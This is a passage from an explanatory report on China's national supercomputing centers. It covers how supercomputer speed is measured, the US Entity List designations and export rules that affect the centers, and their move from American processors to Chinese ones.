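# Chinese national supercomputing centers after US Entity List designations

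## What are China's national supercomputing centers, and how is their power measured?

China's national supercomputing centers are state-backed sites whose very large machines serve universities, government departments and companies. During the 2010s their machines repeatedly took first place in the TOP500, a voluntary ranking of supercomputers published each June and November. Since 2015 the United States has put most of the centers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist of foreign organizations that may receive controlled US goods only under licence, and the centers have turned to Chinese processors. In June 2026 the center in Shenzhen took back first place with a machine called LineShine. The headline speeds are a poor guide to how much AI training such sites could support, because of how people measure supercomputers.

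The Ministry of Science and Technology approved the first center, in the northern port city of Tianjin, in May 2009. Xinhua's *Supercomputing centers unveil new engine for innovation in China* (2019) lists the next five, in order, as Shenzhen, Jinan, Changsha, Guangzhou and Wuxi. Zhengzhou became the seventh. Kunshan, near Shanghai, and Chengdu, in the southwest, joined later.

The science ministry decides which centers count as "national." It approved construction of the Zhengzhou center in April 2019, and Zhengzhou University did most of the building. The ministry then approved the finished site and added it to its official sequence of national centers, according to Zhengzhou University's *Zhengzhou National Super-computing Center officially approved* (2021). Much of the centers' money and management comes from provinces, cities and universities. In Wuxi, the ministry, Jiangsu province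 and the city jointly funded the main machine, according to South China Morning Post's *China’s blacklisted supercomputer organisations*. Sun Yat-sen University's *The National Supercomputing Center* lists the Guangzhou center's founders as the province, the city, the university itself and the National University of Defense Technology, with the ministry in support. Changsha's replacement machine, which started up in October 2022, was a construction project of Hunan province, according to People’s Government of Hunan Province's *Next-generation "Tianhe" Supercomputing System Starts Operation in Changsha* (2022). The centers are therefore not under a single command, and in 2019 Mei Jianping, an official at the science ministry, still described linking them as the next step.

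Most of the publicly described work is ordinary scientific and industrial computing. The Wuxi center's users work in fields including biomedicine, marine science, oil and gas exploration, and financial analysis. The home appliance maker Midea has used the Guangzhou center since 2017, and one of its engineers told China Daily that simulations that once took two to three weeks now take a day or two. Xinhua's *China to Build New National Supercomputing Center* (2019) lists planned uses for the Zhengzhou center, including precision medicine, crop and livestock breeding, and artificial intelligence. Military research is harder to see from outside, but a military university helped found the Guangzhou center and built its best-known machine.

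### Three lines of machines

Three organizations built most of the centers' large systems. The National University of Defense Technology in Changsha built the Tianhe ("Milky Way") line, which has machines in Tianjin, Changsha and Guangzhou. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology (NRCPC) built the Sunway line. Its machines include Sunway BlueLight, a 796-teraflop system that began operating in Jinan in 2011, and the later Sunway TaihuLight in Wuxi, according to TOP500's *China tops supercomputer rankings with new 93 petaflop machine* (2016). Both used Chinese ShenWei processors.

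Sugon, formerly Dawning, is a commercial manufacturer with ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It supplied the Shenzhen center's first large machine, Nebulae, which ranked second in the world in June 2010. More recently, it made the AI chips for a large cluster in Zhengzhou, according to Chik's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026) credits LineShine's design to the Shenzhen center and its cloud-computing company, with partners, so the machine belongs to none of these lines. The centers do share people, however. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, directs the Shenzhen center and is also a professor at Sun Yat-sen University, which helped found the Guangzhou center.

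By 2017, three Chinese machines had taken first place on the TOP500 list of supercomputers. Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, led the November 2010 list at about 2.6 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion arithmetic operations per second) and lost the title to a Japanese machine the following June. Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, led six consecutive lists from 2013 to 2015 at 33.9 petaflops. Both relied on American processors. TaihuLight then led four lists in 2016 and 2017 at 93 petaflops, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Its 40,960 processors were all designed and made in China, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2016).

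### Why one machine has several speeds

Every speed in the last paragraph is sustained performance, the speed a machine achieved while running a particular program. Peak performance is the theoretical speed if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. It equals the number of chips multiplied by the maximum speed of each chip. TaihuLight had 40,960 processors, each capable of about 3.06 trillion operations per second, for a peak of 125 petaflops. Utilization is sustained performance divided by peak performance in the same number format. TaihuLight sustained 93 petaflops, so its utilization was 74 percent.

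Published figures often confuse peak and sustained speed. The South China Morning Post, for example, gives TaihuLight's peak as 93 petaflops, which is its sustained speed. Translation also introduces errors. Sun Yat-sen University's English page lists Tianhe-2's peak as 10.07 petaflops and its sustained speed as 6.14, but the machine had already sustained 33.9 petaflops in 2013. Chinese texts often count in units of ten petaflops, and the translator probably mistook these for single petaflops. The corrected figures are 100.7 and 61.4 petaflops, which fit the machine after a later upgrade.

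The number format matters even more than the gap between peak and sustained speed. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits, and more bits give more precision. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant decimal digits, while FP32 keeps about seven and FP16 about three. Weather and aircraft simulations repeat their calculations over many small steps, so rounding errors can build up. Engineers mostly use FP64 to keep those errors small. AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. It tolerates much lower precision because each update to a model is already a noisy estimate from a sample of the data. Shorter formats also need less memory and much smaller circuits, so designers can fit many more 16-bit units than 64-bit ones on a chip. They have done this in accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs that do many identical operations at once.

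The TOP500 ranks machines by High Performance Linpack (HPL), an FP64 test. The machine solves a system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, where nearly every equation involves every unknown. It uses LU factorization, a systematic form of the elimination method taught in school for two or three equations. This takes roughly (2/3)*n*³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. With ten million unknowns, the coefficients alone would fill 800 terabytes, and the solution would take about 6.7 × 10²⁰ operations, or two hours on a machine of TaihuLight's speed.

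HPL gives most machines a flattering score because the number of operations grows with the cube of *n*, while the amount of data grows only with its square. A processor can therefore reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory, so slow memory has little effect on the score. A companion test, HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient), allows little reuse. Its equations are sparse, meaning that each one involves only a few of the unknowns, as in many physical simulations where each point interacts only with its neighbors. The processor does only an operation or two with each number it fetches before it needs the next one, so memory and network speed limit performance, and scores fall to a few percent of peak or less.

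HPL-MxP, the third test, relies mostly on the low-precision arithmetic used in AI. *HPL-MxP benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2026) describes a procedure with two stages. The machine first does the factorization, which is nearly all the work, at low precision. This is fast but yields only a rough solution. The machine then calculates at high precision how far off that solution is, uses the rough factors to compute a correction, and repeats this stage until the answer is about as accurate as an FP64 solution. The score uses essentially the same operation count as HPL, so a machine with fast low-precision units finishes sooner and gets a much higher score.

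These measures give very different figures for El Capitan, the machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California that ranked first before LineShine. The three test results below come from TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026), and the peak is the laboratory's own figure, as reported in Scientific American's *China's LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings*. An exaflop is a thousand petaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations per second.

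| Measure of El Capitan | Arithmetic | Exaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | FP64 | 2.821 |
| HPL | FP64 | 1.809 |
| HPCG | FP64 | 0.017 |
| HPL-MxP | mostly low precision | 16.7 |

All four figures are correct, and the largest is almost a thousand times the smallest. El Capitan's utilization is 64 percent on HPL and about 0.6 percent on HPCG. Dividing its HPL-MxP score by its FP64 peak would give nearly 600 percent, so utilization is defined using a single number format for both figures. A press release may call a machine "exascale" based on any of these measures, so the word means little without the number format and whether the figure is peak or sustained.

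There is also no fixed rate for converting one score into another. El Capitan's HPL-MxP result is 9.2 times its HPL result. The ratio is 11.5 for Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 24.4 for SoftBank's CHIE-4, and 3.6 for LineShine, which uses general-purpose processors (CPUs) without separate accelerators. Estimating a Chinese machine's other scores from its FP64 speed and the ratios for American machines could easily produce an error of a factor of three.

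The H100-equivalent is a more useful unit for comparing AI capacity. It is a machine's peak 16-bit speed divided by that of one H100, an Nvidia accelerator that became the standard AI training chip in 2023 and 2024. One H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the 16-bit peak of Colossus, a cluster belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, at 2.0 × 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which matches the 200,000 H100s and closely related chips Colossus then contained. Dividing El Capitan's HPL-MxP score by the speed of one H100 gives about 17,000. This understates the machine's capacity because HPL-MxP measures sustained speed rather than peak speed, provided that the test ran at 16 bits and no lower.

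H100-equivalents measure only arithmetic performance. A system of 40,000 chips, each with a quarter of an H100's performance, counts as 10,000 H100-equivalents, but it needs more cabling and power than 10,000 real H100s, and more work from programmers to keep every chip busy. Pilz and colleagues list the gap between theoretical performance and usefulness for large-scale training among the limits of their data.

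### Why the TOP500 is a poor guide to AI training

The choice of format used to hardly matter. According to Pilz and colleagues, FP64 and low-precision speeds rose together until chip designers added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply small blocks of low-precision numbers, and the two have diverged since. They compare two machines that rank close together on the TOP500: Eagle, which Microsoft built with H100s, and Fugaku, a Japanese government machine with no GPUs. Eagle is about 27 percent faster on HPL, but its peak speed at 8 bits, a format now used for some AI training, is nearly seven times Fugaku's.

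An HPL ranking can therefore overstate the AI capacity of a CPU-only machine, which can rank first with only a modest amount, and understate the large capacity of a cluster of AI chips. A high score does show that the machine exists and that its network and software can keep thousands of processors working on a single problem for hours, which large training runs also require. HPL-MxP is closer to AI work, but it also solves a system of equations rather than training a model, and relatively few sites have submitted results.

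The ranking's larger gap is the machines that are never submitted. Submission is voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues give several reasons why companies don't take part. Running HPL takes a cluster and its engineers away from work that earns money. A company that wants publicity can instead write a blog post about its cluster, leaving the size vague so that competitors learn less. Exceptions include Eagle and two machines of the Italian energy company Eni, all in the top ten in 2026. But companies held about 80 percent of the AI computing capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset in early 2025, up from 40 percent in 2019. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, compared with about $600 million for El Capitan.

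Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation told Reuters, in *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026), that if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". His estimate is an informed guess because most of those clusters have no published HPL scores, but the calculations above make it plausible.

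Some public institutions also stay off the TOP500. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) named China's national laboratories and a center at the University of Illinois among those that boycotted the list, even where they ran HPL privately to check a new machine. The November 2026 list added just 27 new systems, the fewest on record, according to TOP500 (2026). No other public source makes up for the missing systems. The dataset by Pilz and colleagues draws on company announcements and news reports as well as the TOP500, but they estimate that it covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

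## Which centers and suppliers did the United States list, and what does a listing forbid?

The United States has put all seven of the older national centers on its Entity List, three in 2015 and four in 2021, along with the main designers of their machines and processors. The rules that made these listings do not name the two newest centers, Kunshan and Chengdu. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, keeps the list and publishes each addition in the Federal Register. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and where appropriate the Treasury, decides who goes on it. A majority can add an organization, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote.

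To list an organization, the committee needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the organization is or may become involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. The published rules give short reasons and little of the underlying evidence. Additions take effect without advance notice, which the bureau said in 2015 would give organizations time to stock up on American goods or set up new aliases.

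The Bureau of Industry and Security made the listings in three rules: *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015), *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) and *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2021). A fourth rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added no entities but greatly expanded what the existing listings prohibit.

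| In force | Organizations | Stated reason | Licence policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 18, 2015 | Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin centers; National University of Defense Technology | American parts in Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, machines thought to serve nuclear explosive activities | Case-by-case review |
| June 24, 2019 | Sugon; Higon; Chengdu Haiguang Integrated Circuit; Chengdu Haiguang Microelectronics Technology; Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology | Military customers (Sugon), military ownership (the institute), corporate ties to Sugon (the other three) | Presumption of denial |
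| April 8, 2021 | Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou centers; Phytium; Sunway Microelectronics; Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center | Buying American goods for work that supports the Chinese military, its modernization or weapons of mass destruction | Presumption of denial |
| October 21, 2022 | No additions; all 16 organizations above receive "footnote 4" | Stopping foreign-made parts based on American technology | Presumption of denial for all 16 |

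The most specific reason dates from 2015, when US officials believed that the defense university's Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which used American parts, served "nuclear explosive activities". In 2019 the bureau described the suspected work as simulations of nuclear explosions and other military simulations. It has published no evidence about particular programs or users. The committee's 2015 licence policy was fairly mild, with case-by-case review for the university and the three centers. The same rule imposed a presumption of denial on seven Pakistani and Emirati parties accused of supporting the Haqqani Network, a militant group.

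In 2019 the committee described Sugon, the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute and the defense university as the three organizations leading China's work on exascale computing. Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers. The Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the People's Liberation Army's General Staff. The other three companies, now better known together as Hygon, went on the list because of who owned them. Sugon owned a majority of Higon. Higon owned a majority of one Chengdu firm, which designed server chips, and a substantial share of the other.

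The Wuxi center was listed in April 2021, though accounts often wrongly date its listing to 2019. The organization listed in 2019 was the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute, a separate body in the same district of the city. The two are easy to confuse because the institute designed the core chips of Sunway TaihuLight, the center's main machine, according to CGTN's *After Huawei, U.S. fills its Entity List with five more Chinese organizations* (2019). For almost two years, an American company needed a licence to sell anything to the institute but could still sell many ordinary goods to the center without one. The National Research Center of Parallel Computer Engineering and Technology, which built TaihuLight, does not appear under that name in any of the three rules.

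The 2021 reason is much vaguer. The bureau accused all seven organizations together of supporting China's military, its military modernization "and/or" its weapons of mass destruction programs. It is unclear which accusation applies to the Jinan center, for example, and the bureau did not name a machine as it had in 2015. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List* (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called supercomputing vital to "many – perhaps almost all – modern weapons and national security systems". Her argument supports restricting supercomputers in general but gives little information about what any one center had done.

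### What a listing forbids

A listing requires anyone who wants to supply a listed center with goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction to get a licence first. It does not freeze the center's money or stop it from building computers.

1. **The item.** It must be "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. This covers anything in the United States and anything of US origin, wherever it is now. It also covers foreign products with more than a minimal share of controlled American content, and some foreign products made with American technology.
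2. **The movement.** The regulations cover exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a country. A distributor in Singapore therefore needs a licence to send American server processors to the Wuxi center, and so does a distributor in Beijing.
3. **The parties.** The requirement applies if the listed organization is the purchaser, an intermediate recipient, the final recipient or the end user. Routing the order through a trading company does not remove it.
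4. **The application.** Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each request. Under a presumption of denial they start from a refusal, and the applicant has to change their minds.

The licence requirement for all 16 organizations covers every item subject to the regulations, from American processors to power supplies and office laptops. The bureau also ruled out licence exceptions, which let many other buyers receive certain goods, such as replacement parts, without an application.

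The licence policy for the 2015 group changed later, with little publicity. The 2019 rule listed the defense university under a presumption of denial, although the bureau's explanation mentioned only a new alias and four new addresses. The three centers stayed under case-by-case review for longer. A copy of the list in the University of Georgia's *Export Control* pages, dating from June 2020 or later, still shows that policy for Guangzhou. The October 2022 rule moved all three centers to a presumption of denial, so the near-ban on the Tianhe sites dates from 2022 rather than 2015.

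### What the early listings left open

The largest gap concerned chips made abroad. Phytium, a processor designer based in Tianjin, relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips. A Chinese-designed chip made in Taiwan did not count as an American product just because the factory used American equipment. Caixin's *U.S. Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Companies to Trade Blacklist* (2021) reported that a person familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg the 2021 listing would not stop Phytium from buying from TSMC. The United States had already closed that route for the telecoms company Huawei with a foreign direct product rule, which extends US licensing to certain foreign goods made with American technology or equipment. It did not apply such a rule to the supercomputing group in 2021.

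Phytium's business extended well beyond supercomputers. It delivered 1.5 million processors in 2020, up from 200,000 the year before, and about 80 percent went to government clients. A listing that blocked American parts but not Taiwanese manufacturing left most of that business intact, at least in principle.

The rules apply only to new exports, reexports and transfers, so a center could also keep running American processors it already had. Each rule let through goods that were already on their way to a port under an actual order when it took effect. But each new shipment of spare parts needed a licence. American chips in a Chinese dealer's warehouse were also covered in principle, since selling them to a listed center counts as a transfer within the country, but US officials would struggle to detect such a sale.

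The list also identifies buyers by name and address, so a buyer using different ones can be missed. After its 2015 listing, the defense university bought goods as "Hunan Guofang Keji University", a romanized form of its Chinese name, using four addresses that were not in its entry. The bureau added the name and addresses in 2019. Later entries cover more variants, including the alias "Shenzhen Cloud Computing Center" for the Shenzhen center and a room in Zhengzhou University's Institute of Drug Research for the Zhengzhou center. Even so, a separate subsidiary with its own name was generally outside the listing until officials identified and added it.

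### How the October 2022 rules closed much of the gap

In October 2022 the bureau added controls on items for use in supercomputers in China, foreign-made goods for named buyers, and advanced chips. The first two most directly affect the national centers and took effect on October 21.

The supercomputer control covers machines with a combined peak speed of at least 100 petaflops in FP64, or 200 petaflops in FP32, within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters) or less. The bureau gave the example of a 6,400-square-foot floor with racks 6.5 feet high, which would hold 400 racks of the size it assumed. Those racks would need to average a quarter of a petaflop each to reach the FP64 threshold. The volume limit presumably excludes large data centers whose ordinary servers reach 100 petaflops only when added together across a very big building.

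TaihuLight, with a peak of 125 petaflops, exceeds the FP64 threshold, and the upgraded Tianhe-2 barely exceeds it at 100.7, provided that each machine fits within the volume limit. Jinan's Sunway BlueLight, at about 0.8 petaflops, falls far short. The definition is based on peak speed, so a poor score on a real program would not exempt a machine. 16-bit speed does not count, so a cluster of AI chips might contribute little toward the threshold. The bureau separately required a licence to send the most capable AI chips, or computers containing them, to any buyer in China.

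Once a machine meets the definition, a supplier needs a licence for a wide range of chips, computers and components if it knows they will go into the machine or help to develop, install, operate or repair it. This is true whether or not the machine's owner is listed, so a large enough system in Kunshan or Chengdu would be covered even though neither center was named. The control also applies to repairs to older machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security pointed out that replacement parts ordinarily eligible for an exception are not eligible if they are for a supercomputer in China.

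Licence applications face a presumption of denial. The bureau expected five additional applications a year under this part of the rule, compared with 1,600 under the new chip controls. The figure is probably low because few suppliers would apply for a licence they expected officials to refuse.

The second change closed the gap that Phytium had used. The bureau attached "footnote 4" to 28 entries on the Entity List, including all 16 in the table. The other 12 are universities, surveillance and AI companies, chip designers and a space research institute. For these organizations, the licence requirement now extends to many goods made outside the United States. A Phytium order at TSMC shows how this works:

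- TSMC's factory depends on major equipment that is itself a product of American technology. The chips it makes therefore pass the rule's product test.
- Phytium has footnote 4 and is the purchaser, so the order also passes the end-user test.
- The chips become subject to US regulations, even though a Chinese company designed them and a Taiwanese company made them.
- TSMC needs a US licence to deliver them, and Phytium's entry carries a presumption of denial.

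Footnote 4 can apply even when the listed organization takes no part in the sale. Suppose a South Korean company sells memory chips to an unlisted server assembler. The seller needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into servers ordered by Sugon or the Wuxi center, and if American technology or equipment brings the chips within the rule. A similar rule covers foreign-made goods for any Chinese supercomputer above the threshold, whoever owns it. The bureau justified this by saying that many supercomputer parts based on American technology come from factories outside the United States, where ordinary export controls would not reach them.

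As written, footnote 4 also applies inside China. If a Shanghai factory uses American equipment to make a processor for a listed center, it needs a licence, because it is transferring a foreign-produced item within the country. The United States has little practical power to enforce this against a Chinese factory, but it has more influence over the companies that sell the factory its equipment. The same 2022 rule required licences to supply Chinese plants that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometers or below. These licence requirements matter for the centers' move to Chinese processors, which also have to be manufactured somewhere.

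The bureau wrote that all 28 organizations were added to the list between 2015 and 2021, but its own table shows that Northwestern Polytechnical University was first listed in 2001 and a space research institute in August 2022. Neither error affects the supercomputing centers, but the table is the safer source for dates.

These changes left gaps. A center could still run the hardware it owned, unlisted affiliates could still buy many goods, and the rules might not cover a supplier without "knowledge" of the real buyer. A center might also be able to rent computing time abroad, because the chips would not have to enter China.

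### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 the bureau tried to deal with affiliates through what the trade press calls the 50 percent affiliates rule, which would extend a listed organization's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organizations. In 2019 officials had to name Higon and the two Chengdu firms in the Sugon group individually. The rule would have covered Higon automatically, because Sugon held a majority stake in it, and the first Chengdu firm, because Higon held a majority stake in that firm. Whether it covered the second would have depended on the exact size of the shareholding, which the bureau described only as "substantial".

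The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the affiliates rule for a year on November 10, 2025, and then extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). Digitimes' *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the truce between the two governments. The suspension does not change the restrictions on organizations with their own entries, so suppliers to the seven centers still need licences. It matters more for subsidiaries and newly created purchasing companies. For instance, the Shenzhen center's cloud-computing company could be treated differently from the center if it is a separate legal entity and the center's listed alias does not cover it.

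Rules that took effect on November 19, 2026, address the rental of computing time. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced AI chips now need a licence, anywhere in the world, if they know that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule applies when total processing performance exceeds 12 million, at one site or across several linked sites. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

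The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent Chinese users from getting around existing controls by using data centers in third countries. Data centers that already provide computing above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. How the rule applies to a national center is less clear, because the rule refers to companies and Caixin described the listed centers as nonprofit public institutions.

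The November 2026 rule also makes it harder for unapproved chip designers to use foreign factories. The bureau already presumed that certain advanced logic chips were controlled data-center chips unless the manufacturer could show otherwise, and it has now narrowed how manufacturers and packaging companies can show this. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau also kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which in 2022 was aimed at goods bound for China.

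The United States has also listed possible intermediaries. In late November 2026 the bureau added the Singapore company Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, citing a significant risk that they would divert advanced computing goods to unauthorized users. It set a presumption of denial for all seven. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the bureau did not say any diversion had occurred. None of the seven is a supercomputing center, and the bureau's stated reason does not connect them with one.

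### China's response

China's recent official measures respond to the wider trade dispute and do not mention the supercomputing centers. In April 2025 its commerce ministry banned exports of dual-use (civilian and military) goods to 16 American organizations. It also put 11 on an "unreliable entity list", which bars them from trade with China and new investment there. Beijing later suspended both measures. On November 9, 2026, the ministry extended the suspensions for two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* and *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (both 2026). That closely matches the American extension to January 10. The ministry attributed both decisions to the latest round of trade talks.

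The truce has not stopped every new restriction. In June 2026 China banned dual-use exports to ten more American companies, among them drone makers and the rare earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026) reported that a ministry spokesperson called the ban a response to Washington's "wrongful act" of adding Chinese firms to a separate list of companies with alleged military links. Like the American rules, the ban also forbids people and organizations in third countries to pass restricted goods, in this case Chinese dual-use goods, to the listed companies.

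## How did the centers replace American processors?

The defense university and the Sunway builders replaced American processors with chips of their own design, while Sugon relied on a design licensed from the American company AMD. Sunway's TaihuLight was already running without American processors in 2016, five years before the United States listed the Wuxi center. The university replaced its American chips in stages after its 2015 listing. Sugon's machines were the easiest to use because they ran existing software, but they were also the most vulnerable to disruption by Washington. The Tianhe and Sunway chips calculate quickly but fetch data slowly, so programmers have had to rewrite a lot of software to use them well.

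### Tianhe: from Intel accelerators to the MT-3000

By the time the university built Tianhe-2, the processors were the main foreign part left. The machine had a Chinese network and a Chinese version of Linux, according to The Next Platform. Each of its 16,000 nodes, the small computers that make up a supercomputer, held two Intel Xeon CPUs and several Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. The Next Platform counts four accelerators per node, but the machine's peak of 54.9 petaflops is consistent with three.

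The university planned to replace these accelerators with Intel's next generation, Knights Landing. *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (Feldman, 2017) reports that the US embargo ended that plan and the university designed its own replacement, the Matrix-2000. Lu Yutong, then director of the Guangzhou center, presented the new design at a conference in Frankfurt in 2015, and the university hoped to install it by 2016. In September 2017 the upgrade was only about a quarter complete, according to HPCwire (2017). Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, who attended the meeting where the university gave the details, was still impressed. He judged the chip roughly equal to Knights Landing and thought two years was a short time to produce both the chip and its software.

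The Matrix-2000 has 128 cores, each performing 16 FP64 operations per clock cycle at 1.2 GHz. Its peak speed is 2.46 teraflops, compared with about 1.0 for the Xeon Phi it replaced. The upgraded machine, Tianhe-2A, had 17,792 nodes, each with two Matrix-2000s and the two Intel Xeons kept from the original system. Based on published chip speeds, the Matrix-2000s supplied about 87 of the machine's 95 peak petaflops and the Xeons the other 7.5. Tianhe-2A still needed the American chips as hosts for the accelerators, though they did little of the arithmetic. In June 2018 it ranked fourth in the TOP500 at 61.4 petaflops, according to Strohmaier (2018).

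A prototype of the next machine, Tianhe-3, replaced the Xeons with 64-core Arm processors from Phytium and paired them with an improved accelerator, the Matrix-2000+. The university then put both kinds of core on a single chip, the MT-3000. *Programming Bare-Metal Accelerators with Heterogeneous Threading Models* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the university, describes how the chip works.

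The MT-3000 has 16 ordinary CPU cores, which run Linux and distribute work. Its 1,536 accelerator cores, divided into four clusters, do nearly all the arithmetic. Each cluster has 24 control cores. Each control core reads one stream of instructions, and 16 accelerator cores execute each instruction in step on different data. An accelerator core can start up to six instructions per cycle. The chip reaches 11.6 teraflops in FP64 at 45.4 gigaflops per watt, which implies a power draw of about 256 watts.

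This arrangement devotes most of the chip to arithmetic and leaves software to manage the hardware and move data. The accelerator clusters have no operating system, so programs must manage their hardware directly, and errors are hard to trace. Accelerator cores can reach only the memory attached to their own cluster, so the CPU cores have to move any data that another cluster needs. The university wrote a compiler, a mathematical library and a programming interface called hthreads to hide some of this complexity. Even with hthreads, Fang and colleagues' sample program for adding two lists of numbers takes 33 lines. Two lines do the adding, and the rest mostly open the device, reserve memory, and copy data in and out.

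The university also wrote a compiler for OpenCL, a standard language for programming accelerators, so that older OpenCL programs could run on the chip. The compiler supports OpenCL 1.2, the version the Matrix-2000 supported in 2017.

### Sunway: from the SW26010 to the SW26010-Pro

The SW26010 in TaihuLight serves as both main processor and accelerator, so the Sunway line had no separate accelerators to replace. The chip has 260 cores, divided into four core groups. In each group, one management core runs the main program and passes the heavy calculations to 64 computing cores arranged in an eight-by-eight grid.

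On most processors, the hardware keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory that the programmer can largely ignore. Each of the SW26010's computing cores has 64 kilobytes of local memory, enough for 8,192 FP64 numbers. *swCaffe* (2019) explains that the program has to control this memory explicitly. A typical program copies a block of data from main memory into local memory, calculates with it, and copies the result back. Good programs start fetching the next block before they finish the current one. Computing cores in the same row or column can also pass data directly to each other without going through main memory.

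The successor, the SW26010-Pro, keeps this design and enlarges most of it. It has six core groups, with 390 cores in all, and each computing core has 256 kilobytes of local memory. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) report in *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap* that any two computing cores in a group can now exchange data directly, whatever their row or column. Programmers can also use part of the local memory as an ordinary cache, according to *Kilometer-Level Coupled Modeling Using 40 Million Cores* (2024).

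Peak speed rose about 4.5 times. The chip has 50 percent more cores, each core handles twice as many numbers per instruction, and The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech* calculates that the clock must be about 50 percent faster. Published FP64 peaks are 13.8 and 14.0 teraflops. The higher figure probably includes the six management cores, which would account for roughly the difference. In FP16 the chip reaches about 55 teraflops, four times its FP64 speed. The MT-3000's FP16 peak is 32.4 teraflops, a little under three times its FP64 peak.

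### Sugon: a licensed design and its limits

Sugon's CPUs come from Hygon, which adapted AMD's first-generation Zen design under licence. They use the x86 instruction set, as Intel and AMD processors do, so they can run existing software written for those chips. In 2018 Sugon, the defense university and the Sunway builders each had a prototype for an exascale machine. TOP500 noted that Hygon's rights covered only the first Zen generation, but suggested that later licences, perhaps including AMD's GPU designs, could allow an exascale x86 machine. A separate TOP500 article warned that Washington could end the plan by cutting off licences.

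The United States listed Sugon and the Hygon companies in June 2019. Sugon had been planning to deliver a two-exaflop machine to the Shenzhen center in 2022. Depei Qian of Beihang University, who had presented the three prototypes in 2018, said in 2021 that Sugon would use a new version of the Hygon CPU with a Hygon accelerator, according to Data Center Dynamics. David Kahaner, founder of the Asian Technology Information Program, doubted that Sugon could make such a change soon and expected a delay. The Shenzhen center's eventual exascale machine, LineShine, uses a different CPU and no accelerators.

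Sugon's approach did lead to a large working machine of the kind Qian described, called ORISE. It has 7,086 nodes, each with one 32-core Hygon CPU and four Hygon accelerators, and a peak of 200 petaflops, a tenth of what Sugon had planned for Shenzhen. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the source of these figures, calls ORISE China's most advanced GPU-based supercomputer but does not give its location. It describes the accelerators as comparable to AMD's MI60 class. The peak works out at about seven teraflops per accelerator.

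The accelerators run programs written in HIP, AMD's programming interface for GPUs, so research groups can port code written for AMD hardware with far less work than a Sunway or Tianhe machine would require. Han and colleagues used all 7,086 nodes to simulate the ageing of reactor steel and sustained 80 petaflops. They report this as 40 percent of the FP64 peak, but the calculation mixed FP32 and FP16, so utilization measured against the peak for those formats would be lower.

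### What slow memory costs

A processor can calculate only as fast as its data arrives, so the table compares each chip's FP64 peak with how fast it can read main memory. The last column divides the peak by the memory speed, which gives the number of operations the chip must perform on each byte it fetches to reach that peak.

| Chip | Machine | FP64 peak (teraflops) | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Operations needed per byte |
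|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix-2000 | Tianhe-2A | 2.46 | 154 | 16 |
| MT-3000 | Tianhe-3 | 11.6 | 120 | 97 |
| SW26010 | Sunway TaihuLight | 3.06 | 136 | 23 |
| SW26010-Pro | New Sunway | 13.8 | 307 | 45 |

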